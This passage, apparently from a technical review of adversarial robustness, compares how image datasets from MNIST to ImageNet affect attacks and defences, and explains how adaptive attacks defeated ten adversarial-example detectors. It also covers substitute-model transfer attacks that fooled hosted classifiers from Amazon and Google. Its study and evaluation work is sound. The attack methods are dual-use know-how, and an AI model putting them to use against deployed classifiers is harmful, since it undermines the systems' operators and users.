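Schmidt and colleagues then looked for the same effect in real images. They trained networks on nested subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of colour photographs of house numbers. For each subset size and attack budget, they reported the best accuracy from several network sizes and training budgets, so that the results depended more on the data than on any one network.

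On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, reaching a given accuracy took considerably more training images under attack than without one. The effect was clearest on SVHN, which is large enough for ordinary accuracy to level off, while robust accuracy kept rising well after that point. On the full CIFAR-10 training set, a PGD-trained network classified almost all attacked training images correctly, but only about 47% of attacked test images. Its ordinary test accuracy was about 87%. On MNIST, the gap in accuracy between attacked training images and attacked test images was small.

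To test the prediction about thresholds, they replaced the first layer of an MNIST network with two fixed threshold filters, ReLU(x − t) for the background and ReLU(1 − x − t) for the ink. With PGD training, these networks needed significantly fewer images to become robust. With ordinary training and t = 0.1, the filters alone gave nearly the best robustness then known at ε = 0.1. The filters made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

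The fixed layer saved the original MNIST network from having to learn the threshold from data. It didn't add any new ability, since the network could have learned such filters itself, as Mądry and colleagues' network did. However, the content of the images evidently matters too. Ding and colleagues found that robust accuracy depended on the number of training images in different ways for binarised MNIST and binarised CIFAR-10, even though both suit a threshold perfectly.

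### Digits and objects in the same picture

PGD training changes a network so much that MNIST networks may not be more robust without it. To test this, Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021), in *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, used ordinary training on MNIST and CIFAR-10 for three kinds of network: LeNet (a small convolutional network), ResNet50 (a much deeper one) and a fully connected network with one hidden layer. They trained 20 pairs of each kind, one network per dataset, and started both networks in a pair from identical random weights. To make this possible, they enlarged the MNIST digits to 32×32 pixels and gave them three colour channels.

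A CIFAR-10 network starts from lower accuracy, so it has less to lose. To allow for this, Kunhardt and colleagues divided the average accuracy over a range of budgets by the accuracy at the start of the range:

R = (average of f(ε) for ε from ε₀ to ε₁) / f(ε₀),

where f(ε) is the accuracy under attack. R is 1 if the attack has no effect and close to 0 if accuracy collapses at once. They used FGSM at nine values of ε from 0 to 0.3. By this measure, the network in Inkawhich's PyTorch tutorial has an R of about 0.69.

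They also blended each digit with a photograph, averaging the two pixel by pixel, to separate the effect of the task from that of the images. They trained some networks to name the digit in these blended pictures and others to name the photographed object. The table gives the average R after training for two of the three kinds of network.

| Images and task | Fully connected | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
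| MNIST, name the digit | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| Blended, name the digit | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| CIFAR-10, name the object | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| Blended, name the object | 0.02 | 0.08 |

On the blended pictures, digit networks were clearly more robust than object networks, although both saw the same kind of image. LeNet showed the same pattern. Kunhardt and colleagues conclude that the task affects robustness, and that the images do too, because digit networks did worse on blended pictures than on plain MNIST.

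The first conclusion is sound, but "task" here includes how strongly the relevant pixels stand out. In a blended picture, the digit's edges are still sharp steps of about 0.5 in brightness, while the object consists of fine shades at half their original contrast. The result could therefore be another effect of the gap suggested by Ding and colleagues' experiments. The second comparison changes two things, because blending both adds clutter and halves the digit's contrast. With a step of 0.5, an attacker with ε = 0.3 can make ink and background equally bright.

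A ResNet50 that starts at about 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and immediately drops to the 10% expected from guessing would have an R of about 0.13, so the measured 0.14 shows little more than that the network's accuracy collapsed early. Most of the range of perturbation sizes, from 0 to 0.3, is far above the usual limit for photographs.

Kunhardt and colleagues also trained networks on MNIST and then CIFAR-10, and in the reverse order. Robustness depended mostly on which dataset came last. ResNet50 had an R of 0.57 on MNIST whether or not it had trained on CIFAR-10 first, and training on MNIST first didn't make it more robust on CIFAR-10 (0.11, compared with 0.14 without). For LeNet and the fully connected network, the differences were also small by the end of training.

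In a more recent test, *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models*, John and Behmanush (2026) took three networks trained on ImageNet, fine-tuned them on MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and attacked them at budgets from 0.001 to 0.5. Their results can't settle the question, because MobileNet's lowest reported accuracy on MNIST is 10.2% under FGSM but 69.6% under PGD, which ought to be the stronger attack.

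### Fashion-MNIST at the same budget

Ding and colleagues also trained and attacked networks on Fashion-MNIST with the same settings they used for MNIST, including ε = 0.3. They made a version with binary pixels by running an edge detector over the images, which leaves only the outlines of the clothes. The CIFAR-10 row, at ε = 8/255, is for comparison.

| Collection | Ordinary training, no attack | PGD training, no attack | PGD training, under PGD |
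|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3% | 99.2% | 95.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.7% | 81.2% | 65.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, edges only | 88.3% | 87.2% | 86.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |

PGD training does not noticeably reduce ordinary accuracy on MNIST, but it lowers it by 11.5 percentage points on Fashion-MNIST and 9.6 on CIFAR-10. The attack then lowers accuracy by another 16 points on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 4 on MNIST.

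Clothes are harder than digits because their images contain greys and their classes are similar. The edge version helps to separate these two effects because it keeps the same classes without the greys. With less detail, ordinary training is less accurate than on the full images, but the attack lowers accuracy by less than one point. Similar classes mainly lower ordinary accuracy, while the greys account for most of the lost robustness. As with saturation, the attacker changes the outlines, not the original photograph.

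A budget of 0.3 may also be too large for clothing. People assigned some MNIST digits to a new class at that budget, and a shirt and a coat can differ by much less than a 3 and an 8. Some of the attacked garments may therefore no longer have a clear true class. If so, 65.3% understates the network's robustness.

Few later results compare the two datasets at the same budget. *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through Adaptive Learning-Driven Multi-Teacher Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that PGD-trained networks at ε = 0.1 reach accuracies under PGD of 90.9% on MNIST and 85.9% on Fashion-MNIST. That would make Fashion-MNIST almost as easy to defend as MNIST, but other results in the paper cast doubt on the evaluation. On Fashion-MNIST, a network trained with FGSM scores 97.3% under FGSM and only 92.1% without an attack. A one-step attack with a random start also fools the undefended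 network slightly more often than PGD does. Durgule, who also used unnormalised pixels, measured only 73.0% on Fashion-MNIST after PGD training at the same budget, which is more believable.

Other papers use different budgets for the two datasets, so their scores on the two can't be compared directly. Schwinn, Raab and Eskofier (2020), in *Towards Rapid and Robust Adversarial Training with One-Step Attacks*, allowed changes of 8/255 on MNIST but 4/255 on Fashion-MNIST. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) uses a smaller training budget for Fashion-MNIST than for MNIST, for the stated reason that Fashion-MNIST is harder. Papers on certified training often leave out Fashion-MNIST. For example, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) tests MNIST at 0.1 and 0.3, CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 8/255, and TinyImageNet at 1/255.

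### Whether clothes predict photographs better than digits do

Fashion-MNIST is a better guide than MNIST to how PGD training behaves on natural images. On Fashion-MNIST, PGD training lowers ordinary accuracy and leaves a wide gap between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack, effects that are hard to see on MNIST. Ding and colleagues describe Fashion-MNIST's behaviour as similar to that of CIFAR-10. A defence that works only because pixels are nearly binary should also be less effective on Fashion-MNIST.

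Fashion-MNIST is a poor guide to the actual scores on photographs. Defended networks keep 65% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST at a perturbation budget nearly ten times the one that reduces their accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 43%, so a defence can do well on Fashion-MNIST and still be far too weak for photographs. For undefended networks, even the resemblance between Fashion-MNIST and photographs is less clear. In the one-step FGSM tests in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), accuracy fell less on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST than on CIFAR-10 (28.9 points) and ImageNet (27.6 points).

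Comparisons between kinds of model can also change with the dataset. In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers that score a new image by its similarity to each training image. They tested them on Fashion-MNIST, KMNIST, a variant of MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, using strong white-box attacks and a gradient-free attack to check for gradient masking. These kernel machines were consistently more robust than neural networks with ordinary training, by up to 40 points.

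On Fashion-MNIST, a kernel machine without adversarial training rivalled adversarially trained neural networks. Yadav and colleagues took 388 test images that all their models classified correctly and searched for the smallest L∞ change that fooled each model. For the median image, the kernel machine needed a larger change than two neural networks adversarially trained at 8/255. But they report that kernel machines don't come this close on every dataset or at every training budget. Someone who had tested only on Fashion-MNIST could easily have concluded that adversarial training was unnecessary.

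## Defences that held on digits and failed on natural images

Some defences leave the classifier unchanged and add a detector meant to recognise adversarial examples so that the system can reject them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers, including the defence by Grosse and colleagues described earlier, which adds an output class for adversarial examples. All ten failed, but some did much better on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, and one did the opposite.

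### Adapting an attack to a detector

Carlini and Wagner considered attackers with three levels of knowledge:

- A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know that there is a detector and attacks the plain classifier.
- A perfect-knowledge attacker knows the detector and its weights, and tries to fool it and the classifier together.
- A limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of detector it is and how the defender trained it, but has neither its weights nor the exact training data. This attacker trains a copy on other data, attacks the copy and relies on transfer.

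They didn't need to run every test on every detector. If the zero-knowledge attack evades a detector, an attacker who knows more can use the same attack. The limited-knowledge attack will also fail if the perfect-knowledge one does.

The perfect-knowledge attack needs a loss that is low only when the label is wrong and the detector raises no alarm. A detector by Gong and colleagues, a separate network with a single output d, is a good example. It flags an image as adversarial when d is positive. Carlini and Wagner combined it with the digit classifier into one classifier with eleven scores. The first ten are the usual logits, and the eleventh is

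(d + 1) × the largest of the ten logits.

Suppose the largest logit is 10. If d = 0.5, the eleventh score is 15, so the combined classifier outputs "adversarial". If d = −0.2, the eleventh score is 8, so it outputs the digit whose logit is 10. An attacker who gives the target digit the highest of all eleven scores has therefore fooled both networks. The eleventh score also stays on roughly the same scale as the logits, so the Carlini-Wagner attack can find a constant c that balances its two goals.

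This attack always succeeded on MNIST, with an average L2 distance of 2.31, compared with 2.05 for the undefended network. An attacker with limited knowledge did nearly as well. Carlini and Wagner tested Grosse and colleagues' defence by giving the attacker and the defender half of the training images each. Attacks transferred 98% of the time, the same rate as without the defence, and the average distance rose only from 5.1 to 5.3.

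Grosse and colleagues' detector caught 98.5% of adversarial digits in the zero-knowledge attack, in which the attacker does not adapt to the detector. Under the same attack on CIFAR-10, for which the researchers had made no claims, it could catch 70% of adversarial images only by also flagging 40% of ordinary photographs. If 100 of every 10,000 pictures were adversarial, it would catch 70 of them and raise 3,960 false alarms.

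### Kernel density estimation

Feinman and colleagues' kernel density detector was the most effective of the ten on MNIST. It uses h(x), the activations of the network's last hidden layer for an image x. If the network labels x as a 7, the detector compares h(x) with the activations h(s) for every training image s of a 7 and computes

the average over s of exp(−‖h(x) − h(s)‖² / σ²).

The detector flags x if this score is too low. With σ = 1 and two training images, an image at distances 0.5 and 1 from them scores 0.57, while one at distances 2 and 2.5 scores 0.01. The idea is that an adversarial image may get the label "7" without resembling the real 7s inside the network.

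The detector caught zero-knowledge attacks on MNIST. To get past it, Carlini and Wagner added a second penalty to their attack:

max(−log score(x′) − m, 0),

where m is the median of −log score over the training images. The penalty disappears once the altered image looks at least as typical as the median training image. They first made an ordinary adversarial example, then used it as the starting point for a search with the penalty included. To save time, each search began with only 100 randomly chosen training images. The attack worked, but the average L2 distance rose from 2.05 to 3.81, at which point people begin to notice the changes. An attacker who had only 5% of the training data, none of it used by the detector, needed the same distance.

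On CIFAR-10, the zero-knowledge attack was enough to defeat the defence, which relies on adversarial images scoring lower than the originals. In 80% of cases, the adversarial image scored higher than the photograph it came from.

Carlini and Wagner's explanation is that the detector is really a nearest-neighbour classifier using a neural network's features, and such classifiers do well on MNIST. This fits later tests by Schott and colleagues, in which a classifier that gave each digit the label of its nearest training image withstood L2 attacks much better than an ordinary network.

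### A detector that depended on blank borders

Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector shows how a property of MNIST can be mistaken for a property of adversarial examples. The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of images varies and ranks them from most to least variation. It could pick out adversarial digits because they had unusually large components in the low-ranked directions.

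Carlini and Wagner found that the detector worked on MNIST because each digit has a blank border, where the pixels are almost always exactly zero. The last 74 of the 784 principal components lie mostly on these pixels and account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance in the training set. An ordinary attack slightly brightens some border pixels, and the change shows up in these components. Photographs have no such border, and on CIFAR-10 the components showed no detectable difference between clean and adversarial images. Even on MNIST, an attacker can avoid detection by changing only the high-ranked components.

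### Dropout, which did better on photographs

Feinman and colleagues' other detector uses dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons. It runs the network 30 times on the same image, with different neurons switched off each time, and flags the image if the output probabilities vary too much. The detector caught 75% of Carlini-Wagner attacks on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 when the attacker did not know it was in use.

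Carlini and Wagner first adapted their attack using the kind of combined score that had worked against Gong and colleagues' detector. The dropout detector still caught 60% of the resulting images, because it measures variation in probabilities instead of logits and no single value of c worked well. They then drew several fixed versions of the network, each with different neurons switched off, and looked for one perturbation that made all of them give the target label, which succeeded 98% of the time. A researcher who had stopped after the first attempt could have reported a strong defence against white-box attacks.

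The defence raised the average distance from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST, a factor of 1.8, and to 1.1 on CIFAR-10, about five times the undefended figure. The likely reason for the difference is that the perturbation has to transfer between random versions of the network, and transfer required a larger increase in distance on CIFAR-10. Transfer took about four times the usual distance there, compared with 2.5 times between two undefended MNIST networks (5.1 instead of 2.05).

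Kernel density estimation did slightly better than dropout on MNIST, although Carlini and Wagner call dropout's 3.68 the largest distance in their study. On CIFAR-10, dropout was the best of the ten defences and kernel density estimation was useless. Dropout's advantage on photographs is smaller than the factor of five suggests, because people still couldn't see the changes. On MNIST, its smaller factor made the changes almost visible.

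The table gives each detector's main result. Distances are average L2 distances under the adapted attack, and detection rates are for the zero-knowledge attack.

| Detector | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra output class | distance 2.05 → 2.26 | 70% detected with 40% false alarms |
| Separate network on the image | distance 2.05 → 2.31 | distance up by less than 5% |
| Separate network on inner layers | designed for CIFAR-10 | distance 0.169 → 0.227 |
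| PCA of the image | works only through blank borders | no detectable difference |
| Classifier on a few PCA components | easier to fool than an ordinary convolutional network | not tested |
| PCA of inner layers (first stage) | 62% detected with 37% false alarms | 56% detected with 40% false alarms |
| Statistical test on a set of images | fails with 100 images | fails with 10,000 images |
| Kernel density estimation | distance 2.05 → 3.81 | adversarial images usually look more typical |
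| Dropout | distance 2.05 → 3.68 | distance up about fivefold, to 1.1 |
| Blurring the image | no increase in distance | no separate figure |

### What a result on digits implies elsewhere

A common rule of thumb is that a defence that fails on MNIST is in doubt everywhere, but that success on MNIST is only weak evidence for it. Doubting a defence that fails there is reasonable because MNIST gives defenders nearly ideal conditions, with high accuracy, few classes and a wide gap between ink and background. This inference is most reliable when the cause of the failure is not specific to digits. For example, blurring an image by replacing each pixel with the average of a 3×3 square is the same as adding a fixed convolutional layer, so an attacker can include it in the network and attack as usual, whether the images are digits or photographs.

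Li and Li tested their detector, which applies PCA to inner layers, on ImageNet against the older attack by Szegedy and colleagues. Its first stage caught 80% of adversarial examples without any false alarms. Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack, and the detector did badly on both smaller datasets. A test on digits with a stronger attack would have taken less compute and been more informative than the original test on large photographs.

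Defences can fail in different ways. Dropout failed on MNIST in the sense that an adapted attack beat it at less than twice the usual distance, and this result was a poor guide to dropout's effect on CIFAR-10. A flaw in a defence's logic is likely to carry over to other images, but the amount of protection the defence provides may not.

Kernel density estimation and PCA of the image both looked useful on MNIST for reasons that didn't apply to photographs. Carlini and Wagner found that on CIFAR-10, defences previously tested only on MNIST typically had an inaccurate classifier, failed to detect even FGSM, or were weaker than the other defences.

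If a defence withstands a strong attack on digits, that is some evidence that it will help on natural images. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training held up against attack on MNIST and also helped on CIFAR-10, although much less. Their MNIST results were a good reason to try the method on photographs, but gave no way to predict how well it would work there.

### Advice for testing a defence

Carlini and Wagner end with five recommendations. They thought many of these might seem obvious, but most of the papers they examined followed none of them.

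- Use the strongest known attacks. FGSM is acceptable as a first test but not as the only one.
- Show that an attacker who knows about the defence can't get past it.
- For detectors, report how many adversarial images they catch and how many ordinary images they wrongly flag, preferably including the detection rate at 1% false alarms.
- Test on more than MNIST. They considered CIFAR-10 reasonable at the time, but expected that better defences might need harder datasets such as ImageNet.
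- Release the code. For seven of the ten detectors, they had to write their own version because the code wasn't available, even on request.

*Detecting Adversarial Perturbations Through Spatial Behavior in Activation Spaces* (Katzir and Elovici, 2018) proposed a detector that classifies each layer's activations by their nearest neighbours. An adversarial image of a dog should resemble other dogs in the early layers and, say, cats in the later ones, so the detector looks for unlikely sequences of labels. Katzir and Elovici trained it only on ordinary images so that it would not depend on a particular attack.

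Katzir and Elovici report a detection AUC of 0.95 against the Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10. This means that the detector gives a randomly chosen adversarial image a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen ordinary one 95% of the time. Even with that AUC, if the scores of both groups followed bell curves of equal width, the detector would catch only half of the adversarial images when set to flag 1% of ordinary ones by mistake.

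In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and seven co-authors strongly recommended running gradient-free attacks as well as gradient-based ones, to check for gradient masking.

### The case for small benchmarks

Digits are still a reasonable place to start. Carlini and Wagner could trace a detector's success to a few border pixels because MNIST images are small and uniform enough to inspect. They also tested a classifier that sees only some PCA components, training 26 versions with different numbers of components. The best was nearly three times as hard to fool as the version with all 784, but the apparent benefit disappeared when they compared it with an ordinary convolutional network. Such thorough checks are much easier to run on digits than on large photographs. For small digit networks, exact solvers can also determine whether an attack has missed an adversarial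 example.

A small dataset can also reveal faults that don't show up in robust accuracy. In *MNIST-C*, Mu and Gilmer (2019) considered MNIST still useful for prototypes because experiments on it run quickly. They corrupted its test digits with 15 kinds of change, chosen from a list of 31, including noise, blur, fog, rotation and lines drawn across the digit. The changes had to cause errors, leave the digit readable, be plausible outside the laboratory and differ from each other. They are not optimised against a particular network, so every model is tested on the same images.

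The table gives some of the results for an ordinary network, a network trained with Mądry and colleagues' PGD method, and ABS, a model by Schott and colleagues that classifies digits by reconstructing them.

| Test digits | Ordinary | PGD-trained | ABS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 99.2% | 98.4% | 99.0% |
| Brighter | 97.3% | 44.6% | 98.1% |
| Impulse noise | 95.2% | 57.5% | 97.1% |
| Fog | 91.7% | 65.2% | 52.1% |
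| Inverted stripe | 91.5% | 62.5% | 24.4% |
| Shifted | 56.3% | 53.8% | 50.2% |
| Edges only | 67.2% | 79.8% | 62.8% |
| Average of all 15 and unaltered | 91.2% | 80.1% | 82.5% |

PGD training more than doubled the average error rate. Mu and Gilmer attribute this to the thresholds that such networks learn on MNIST, and the results on brightened digits fit that explanation. Once the background is bright enough to cross the threshold, the network can no longer distinguish it from ink. The same change barely affected the ordinary network.

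Adversarial training greatly improves accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, a similar collection of corrupted photographs. Someone who had tested it only on corrupted digits might have rejected it as harmful. This is a second case, after dropout, in which a poor result on digits didn't carry over. But the failure on MNIST-C was informative about MNIST, since it showed that a network with high L∞ robustness could depend on a single crude rule.

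MNIST-C doesn't measure the worst case, and a high score on it means little if the network has trained on the same corruptions. When Mu and Gilmer fine-tuned the ordinary network on all 31 corruptions, its average accuracy on them rose to 98.0%. When they left out one corruption at a time and tested on that one, the average rose only from 90.4% to 91.7%.

In 2025, Schwinn and a different group of co-authors made a similar argument for simpler, measurable objectives in adversarial research on language models. Digit classification has such objectives, since each test image has a label to score against and anyone can check whether a perturbation exceeds ε.

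### Neural variability

Two papers from 2026 make robustness claims that rest mainly on small grayscale images. Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, took their idea from the brain, where neurons respond differently each time an animal sees the same thing. They added random noise inside a small convolutional network trained on Fashion-MNIST, as follows:

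1. Train the network normally.
2. Feed it ordinary images and attacked versions of them, and record how the activations of one layer differ.
3. Compute the covariance of these differences, which describes how much each neuron's activation changes and which neurons change together.
4. Add random noise with the same covariance to that layer.
5. Freeze the layers up to that point and retrain the rest on ordinary images, with the noise switched on.

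The noise is therefore strongest in the directions in which attacks move the activations. They compared it with two kinds of noise that were independent for each neuron, one that varied in strength between neurons and one that was equally strong everywhere. All three had the same average variance per neuron. The table shows accuracy at ε = 0.16.

| Attack | No noise | Equal noise | Noise varying by neuron | Correlated noise |
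|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 16% | 35% | 39% | 50% |
| PGD | 0% | 9% | 13% | 35% |
| AutoPGD, which adjusts its step size | 0% | 4% | 8% | 33% |
| Square, gradient-free | 6% | 59% | 71% | 75% |

The structure of the noise clearly affects robustness to these attacks. The results also pass two of the usual checks for masked gradients, since PGD is stronger than a single-step attack and the white-box attacks are stronger than the black-box one.

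But Preble and colleagues do not describe averaging gradients over the noise, which Athalye and colleagues recommend for attacking random defences. Carlini and Wagner's dropout attack went from failing on most images to succeeding on 98% once it accounted for many random versions of the network. The 33% could also fall if the attack averaged over the noise, so it is best read as a loose upper bound.

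Even under the attacks Preble and colleagues used, adversarial training did better than correlated noise, with 74% accuracy compared with 57% under PGD at ε = 0.1. Strong noise also reduced accuracy on ordinary images. They acknowledge both points and call their method a proof of concept.

They did run a small test on natural images. They fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer on CIFAR-10 to over 98% accuracy, added noise after its first block and attacked it with PGD at 4/255 and 8/255. At the best noise strength for each budget, correlated noise gave significantly higher accuracy than the alternatives in four runs. This is some evidence that the effect isn't specific to clothing. The test doesn't show how, on photographs, the method compares with adversarial training or how it would do against AutoPGD or a gradient-free attack.

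### Kernel machines

The kernel machines tested by Yadav and colleagues did remarkably well on Fashion-MNIST. A kernel machine computes its class scores as

f(x) = α₁K(x, x₁) + α₂K(x, x₂) + … + αₙK(x, xₙ),

where x₁ to xₙ are the training images, the α are learned weights and K measures similarity. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − z‖²/2σ²). On Fashion-MNIST at ε = 8/255, one kernel machine kept 66.3% accuracy without adversarial training, while LeNet, a small convolutional network, kept 26.9%.

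On KMNIST at ε = 40/255, Yadav and colleagues report 73.4% for a Gaussian kernel machine and 28.0% for an adversarially trained LeNet. This comparison favours the kernel machine because they trained the LeNet at 16/255, and networks often lose robustness quickly beyond the ε used in training, as Durgule's did. A fairer test would also include a network trained at 40/255.

The attacks were more thorough than in many such papers. Yadav and colleagues ran both 100-step PGD and AutoPGD, and kept the lower accuracy. They also used SPSA, a black-box attack that estimates the gradient by moving all pixels slightly in random directions and comparing the losses. SPSA was weaker than PGD on most models, as expected. The exception was a fast approximation of one kind of kernel machine, where SPSA was stronger, and they warn readers not to trust the white-box results for that model.

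But SPSA can't rule out every kind of masking. Its trial moves were at most 0.001 per pixel, so both SPSA and PGD could fail against a model that isn't robust if its loss is almost flat over that distance. In Schott and colleagues' tests, the Boundary Attack, which uses only the model's decisions, exposed a weakness of this kind in Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network. The Boundary Attack would be a useful further test here, especially because Yadav and colleagues found that smaller values of σ, which make similarity fall off faster, increased measured robustness.

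Yadav and colleagues tested far less on natural images. They used all ten classes of SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, but only five two-class problems from CIFAR-10, such as dog versus ship. Their best model on SVHN, a variant of the Gaussian kernel machine that learns which combinations of pixels matter, had an accuracy of 82.5% without an attack and 21.3% under attack with a budget of 8/255. The plain Gaussian kernel machine was more robust, with 34.4% accuracy at the same budget, but classified only 62.6% of unaltered images correctly.

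On CIFAR-10, kernel machines beat fully connected networks in four of the five problems, by up to 4 points. Kernel machines and LeNet were about equally robust under L2, and LeNet was more robust under L∞. These results don't support the paper's statement that kernel machines are consistently more robust than both kinds of network on CIFAR-10. Yadav and colleagues say they limited the study to simpler datasets, where kernel machines are competitive.

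Their results also show that the more robust of two networks on one small grayscale dataset can be the less robust on another. They compared LeNet with a much larger convolutional network at a perturbation size of 8/255, both with ordinary training. On Fashion-MNIST, LeNet kept 26.9% accuracy and the larger network 0.02%. On KMNIST, LeNet kept 87.3% and the larger network 95.0%.

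## Attacking large image models

FGSM and PGD work the same way on photographs as on digits, but with more input values. An attacker who has the model's weights needs only very small changes. Liu, Chen and colleagues (*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, 2016) fooled each of five ImageNet networks with a root-mean-square change of less than 2 brightness levels out of 255. The two small MNIST networks that Szegedy and colleagues attacked in 2013 needed a change of about 15 to 17 levels.

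Companies keep the weights of many large models secret, so outside attackers often make adversarial examples on another model and try them on the target. These transfer attacks usually need larger perturbations, and results on MNIST digits are a less reliable guide to them.

### How an attack transfers

The attacker needs a substitute, which is a model for a similar task whose weights the attacker has. The attack goes as follows:

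1. Compute gradients on the substitute and use them to alter the image until the substitute misclassifies it.
2. Give the altered image to the target, the model that the attacker wants to fool.
3. Record the target's answer. The transfer rate is the share of altered images that the target misclassifies.

The attacker never uses the target's own gradients, so masking them doesn't stop the attack.

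Suppose the four-pixel model from earlier is the target, and the substitute's weights have the same signs as the target's except on the fourth pixel. FGSM on the substitute moves the first three pixels in the right direction and the fourth in the wrong one. The target's score falls by ε × (2 + 1 + 3 − 2) = 4ε, compared with 8ε for a white-box attack. Since the score starts at 0.5, the transferred attack needs a budget above 0.125 to flip the class, twice that of the white-box attack.

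Different simple digit classifiers tend to have the same signs on most of their important weights. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of the field, shows two linear classifiers that learned similar weights from different sets of MNIST 3s and 7s.

### Transfer between digit classifiers

Szegedy and colleagues measured how transfer on MNIST depends on the size of the perturbation. They found the smallest perturbations that fooled one network, about 0.06 per pixel, then scaled them up to 0.1. The table shows the error rates these caused in two other networks.

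| Perturbation | Different design, same training images | Same design, different training images |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest that fools the first network | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Scaled up to 0.1 | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise of 0.1 | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The smallest perturbation that fools the first network moves an image only just past that network's decision boundary. Another network's boundary often seems to lie a little further in the same direction, so a modestly larger perturbation makes many more examples transfer.

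Adversarial examples don't transfer equally well in both directions between two models. In Goodfellow and colleagues' test of adversarial training, FGSM examples from the ordinary maxout network caused 19.6% error in the adversarially trained one. Examples from the adversarially trained network caused 40.9% error in the ordinary one, less than half the error from a white-box attack on the ordinary network.

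Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, tested transfer between several kinds of MNIST classifier. They trained five neural networks on separate sets of 10,000 digits and found that, for every pair of networks, at least 49% of the FGSM examples made for one at ε = 0.3 fooled the other. For logistic regression, a linear method, the rate was over 94%. Attacks also transferred between different kinds of classifier, but very unevenly. The decision tree misclassified 47% to 89% of the examples, depending on which classifier they were made for, while the neural network misclassified 0.8% to 38%. The perturbations made for the decision tree were about a tenth as large as the others, which may account for some of the lowest rates.

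### Copying a model through its answers

An attacker may have no training data for a substitute model. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) used the target model to label the data. They started with a few digits and trained a substitute on the target's labels for them. They then generated new images by changing the existing ones in directions that quickly changed the substitute's output, labeled these with the target too, and retrained. This concentrates the queries near the boundaries between classes, which the substitute has to copy.

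The target was a digit classifier that MetaMind, an online service, had trained automatically on MNIST images the attackers uploaded. It was 94.97% accurate, and the attackers could see only the labels it gave. Starting from 150 MNIST test digits, they built a substitute model that was 81.2% accurate. The target misclassified 84.24% of the FGSM examples made on the substitute at ε = 0.3. When they started instead from 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad, the substitute was only 67.0% accurate, but the target still misclassified 78.72% of the examples. So a substitute can be a poor digit classifier and still share enough of the target's decision boundaries for attacks to transfer.

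The transferred errors were unevenly spread over the nine wrong digits. At ε = 0.25, the target classified 89% of the altered 3s as 8s, and with larger budgets it classified most digits as 4s or 8s. An attacker who wanted one of those labels would often have got it without targeting it.

The same approach worked on classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, which misclassified 96.19% and 88.94% of the adversarial examples. According to *Transferability in Machine Learning*, the attack used only 800 queries and a logistic regression substitute model.

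### Larger networks and stronger training

Mądry and colleagues concluded that transfer weakens as networks get larger and as they train against stronger attacks. They tested this most fully on CIFAR-10, using PGD examples at 8/255. The table shows the accuracy left when the substitute and the target have the same design and training but different starting weights.

| Training of both networks | Narrow networks | Wide networks |
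|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.6% | 0.0% |
| On FGSM examples | 40.3% | 0.0% |
| On PGD examples | 57.7% | 64.2% |

PGD training makes adversarial examples transfer less well. For a transfer attack to work, the substitute also has to be trained similarly to the target. Examples made on an ordinary wide network lowered a PGD-trained wide network's accuracy only from 87.3% to 86.0%.

The evidence on size is weaker. Wide PGD-trained networks are more accurate than narrow ones under transferred attacks, but they are also more accurate before the attack. The attack lowers their accuracy by 23.1 points, compared with 21.7 for the narrow ones. With ordinary training, attacks transfer between wide networks on every image. Mądry and colleagues also enlarged an ordinarily trained MNIST network and saw only a mild increase in accuracy on transferred examples. None of this suggests that size alone will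 protect a large model.

On MNIST, they also compared the gradients of separately trained networks for the same digit. The gradients of two ordinary networks were somewhat correlated, but those of two networks trained on FGSM examples were much less correlated. This fits the four-pixel example, where transfer depends on how well the two sets of weights agree.

### Transfer between ImageNet networks

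Goodfellow and colleagues had suggested, based on their work on MNIST, that different models learn similar weights and make the same mistakes. If this were also true of models that classify photographs, an attack that made one network classify an image as a chosen object should often make other networks do the same.

Liu and colleagues tested this on 100 ImageNet photographs that all five of their networks classified correctly. Three of the networks were ResNets of different depths, and the others were GoogLeNet and VGG-16. For targeted attacks, they picked a label for each photograph that was far from the true one. They either attacked one network, or attacked four together and tested the result on the fifth.

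| Attack made on | Accuracy left on another network, untargeted | Another network gives the target label, targeted |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 5–39% | 0–4% |
| Four networks together | 0–6% | 11–46% |

Untargeted attacks transferred well, as they had on digits. Targeted attacks on a single network almost never transferred, even though every one succeeded on the network it was made for, and larger perturbations didn't help. Attacking several networks works better, probably because a perturbation that fools four networks can't depend on the peculiarities of any one of them.

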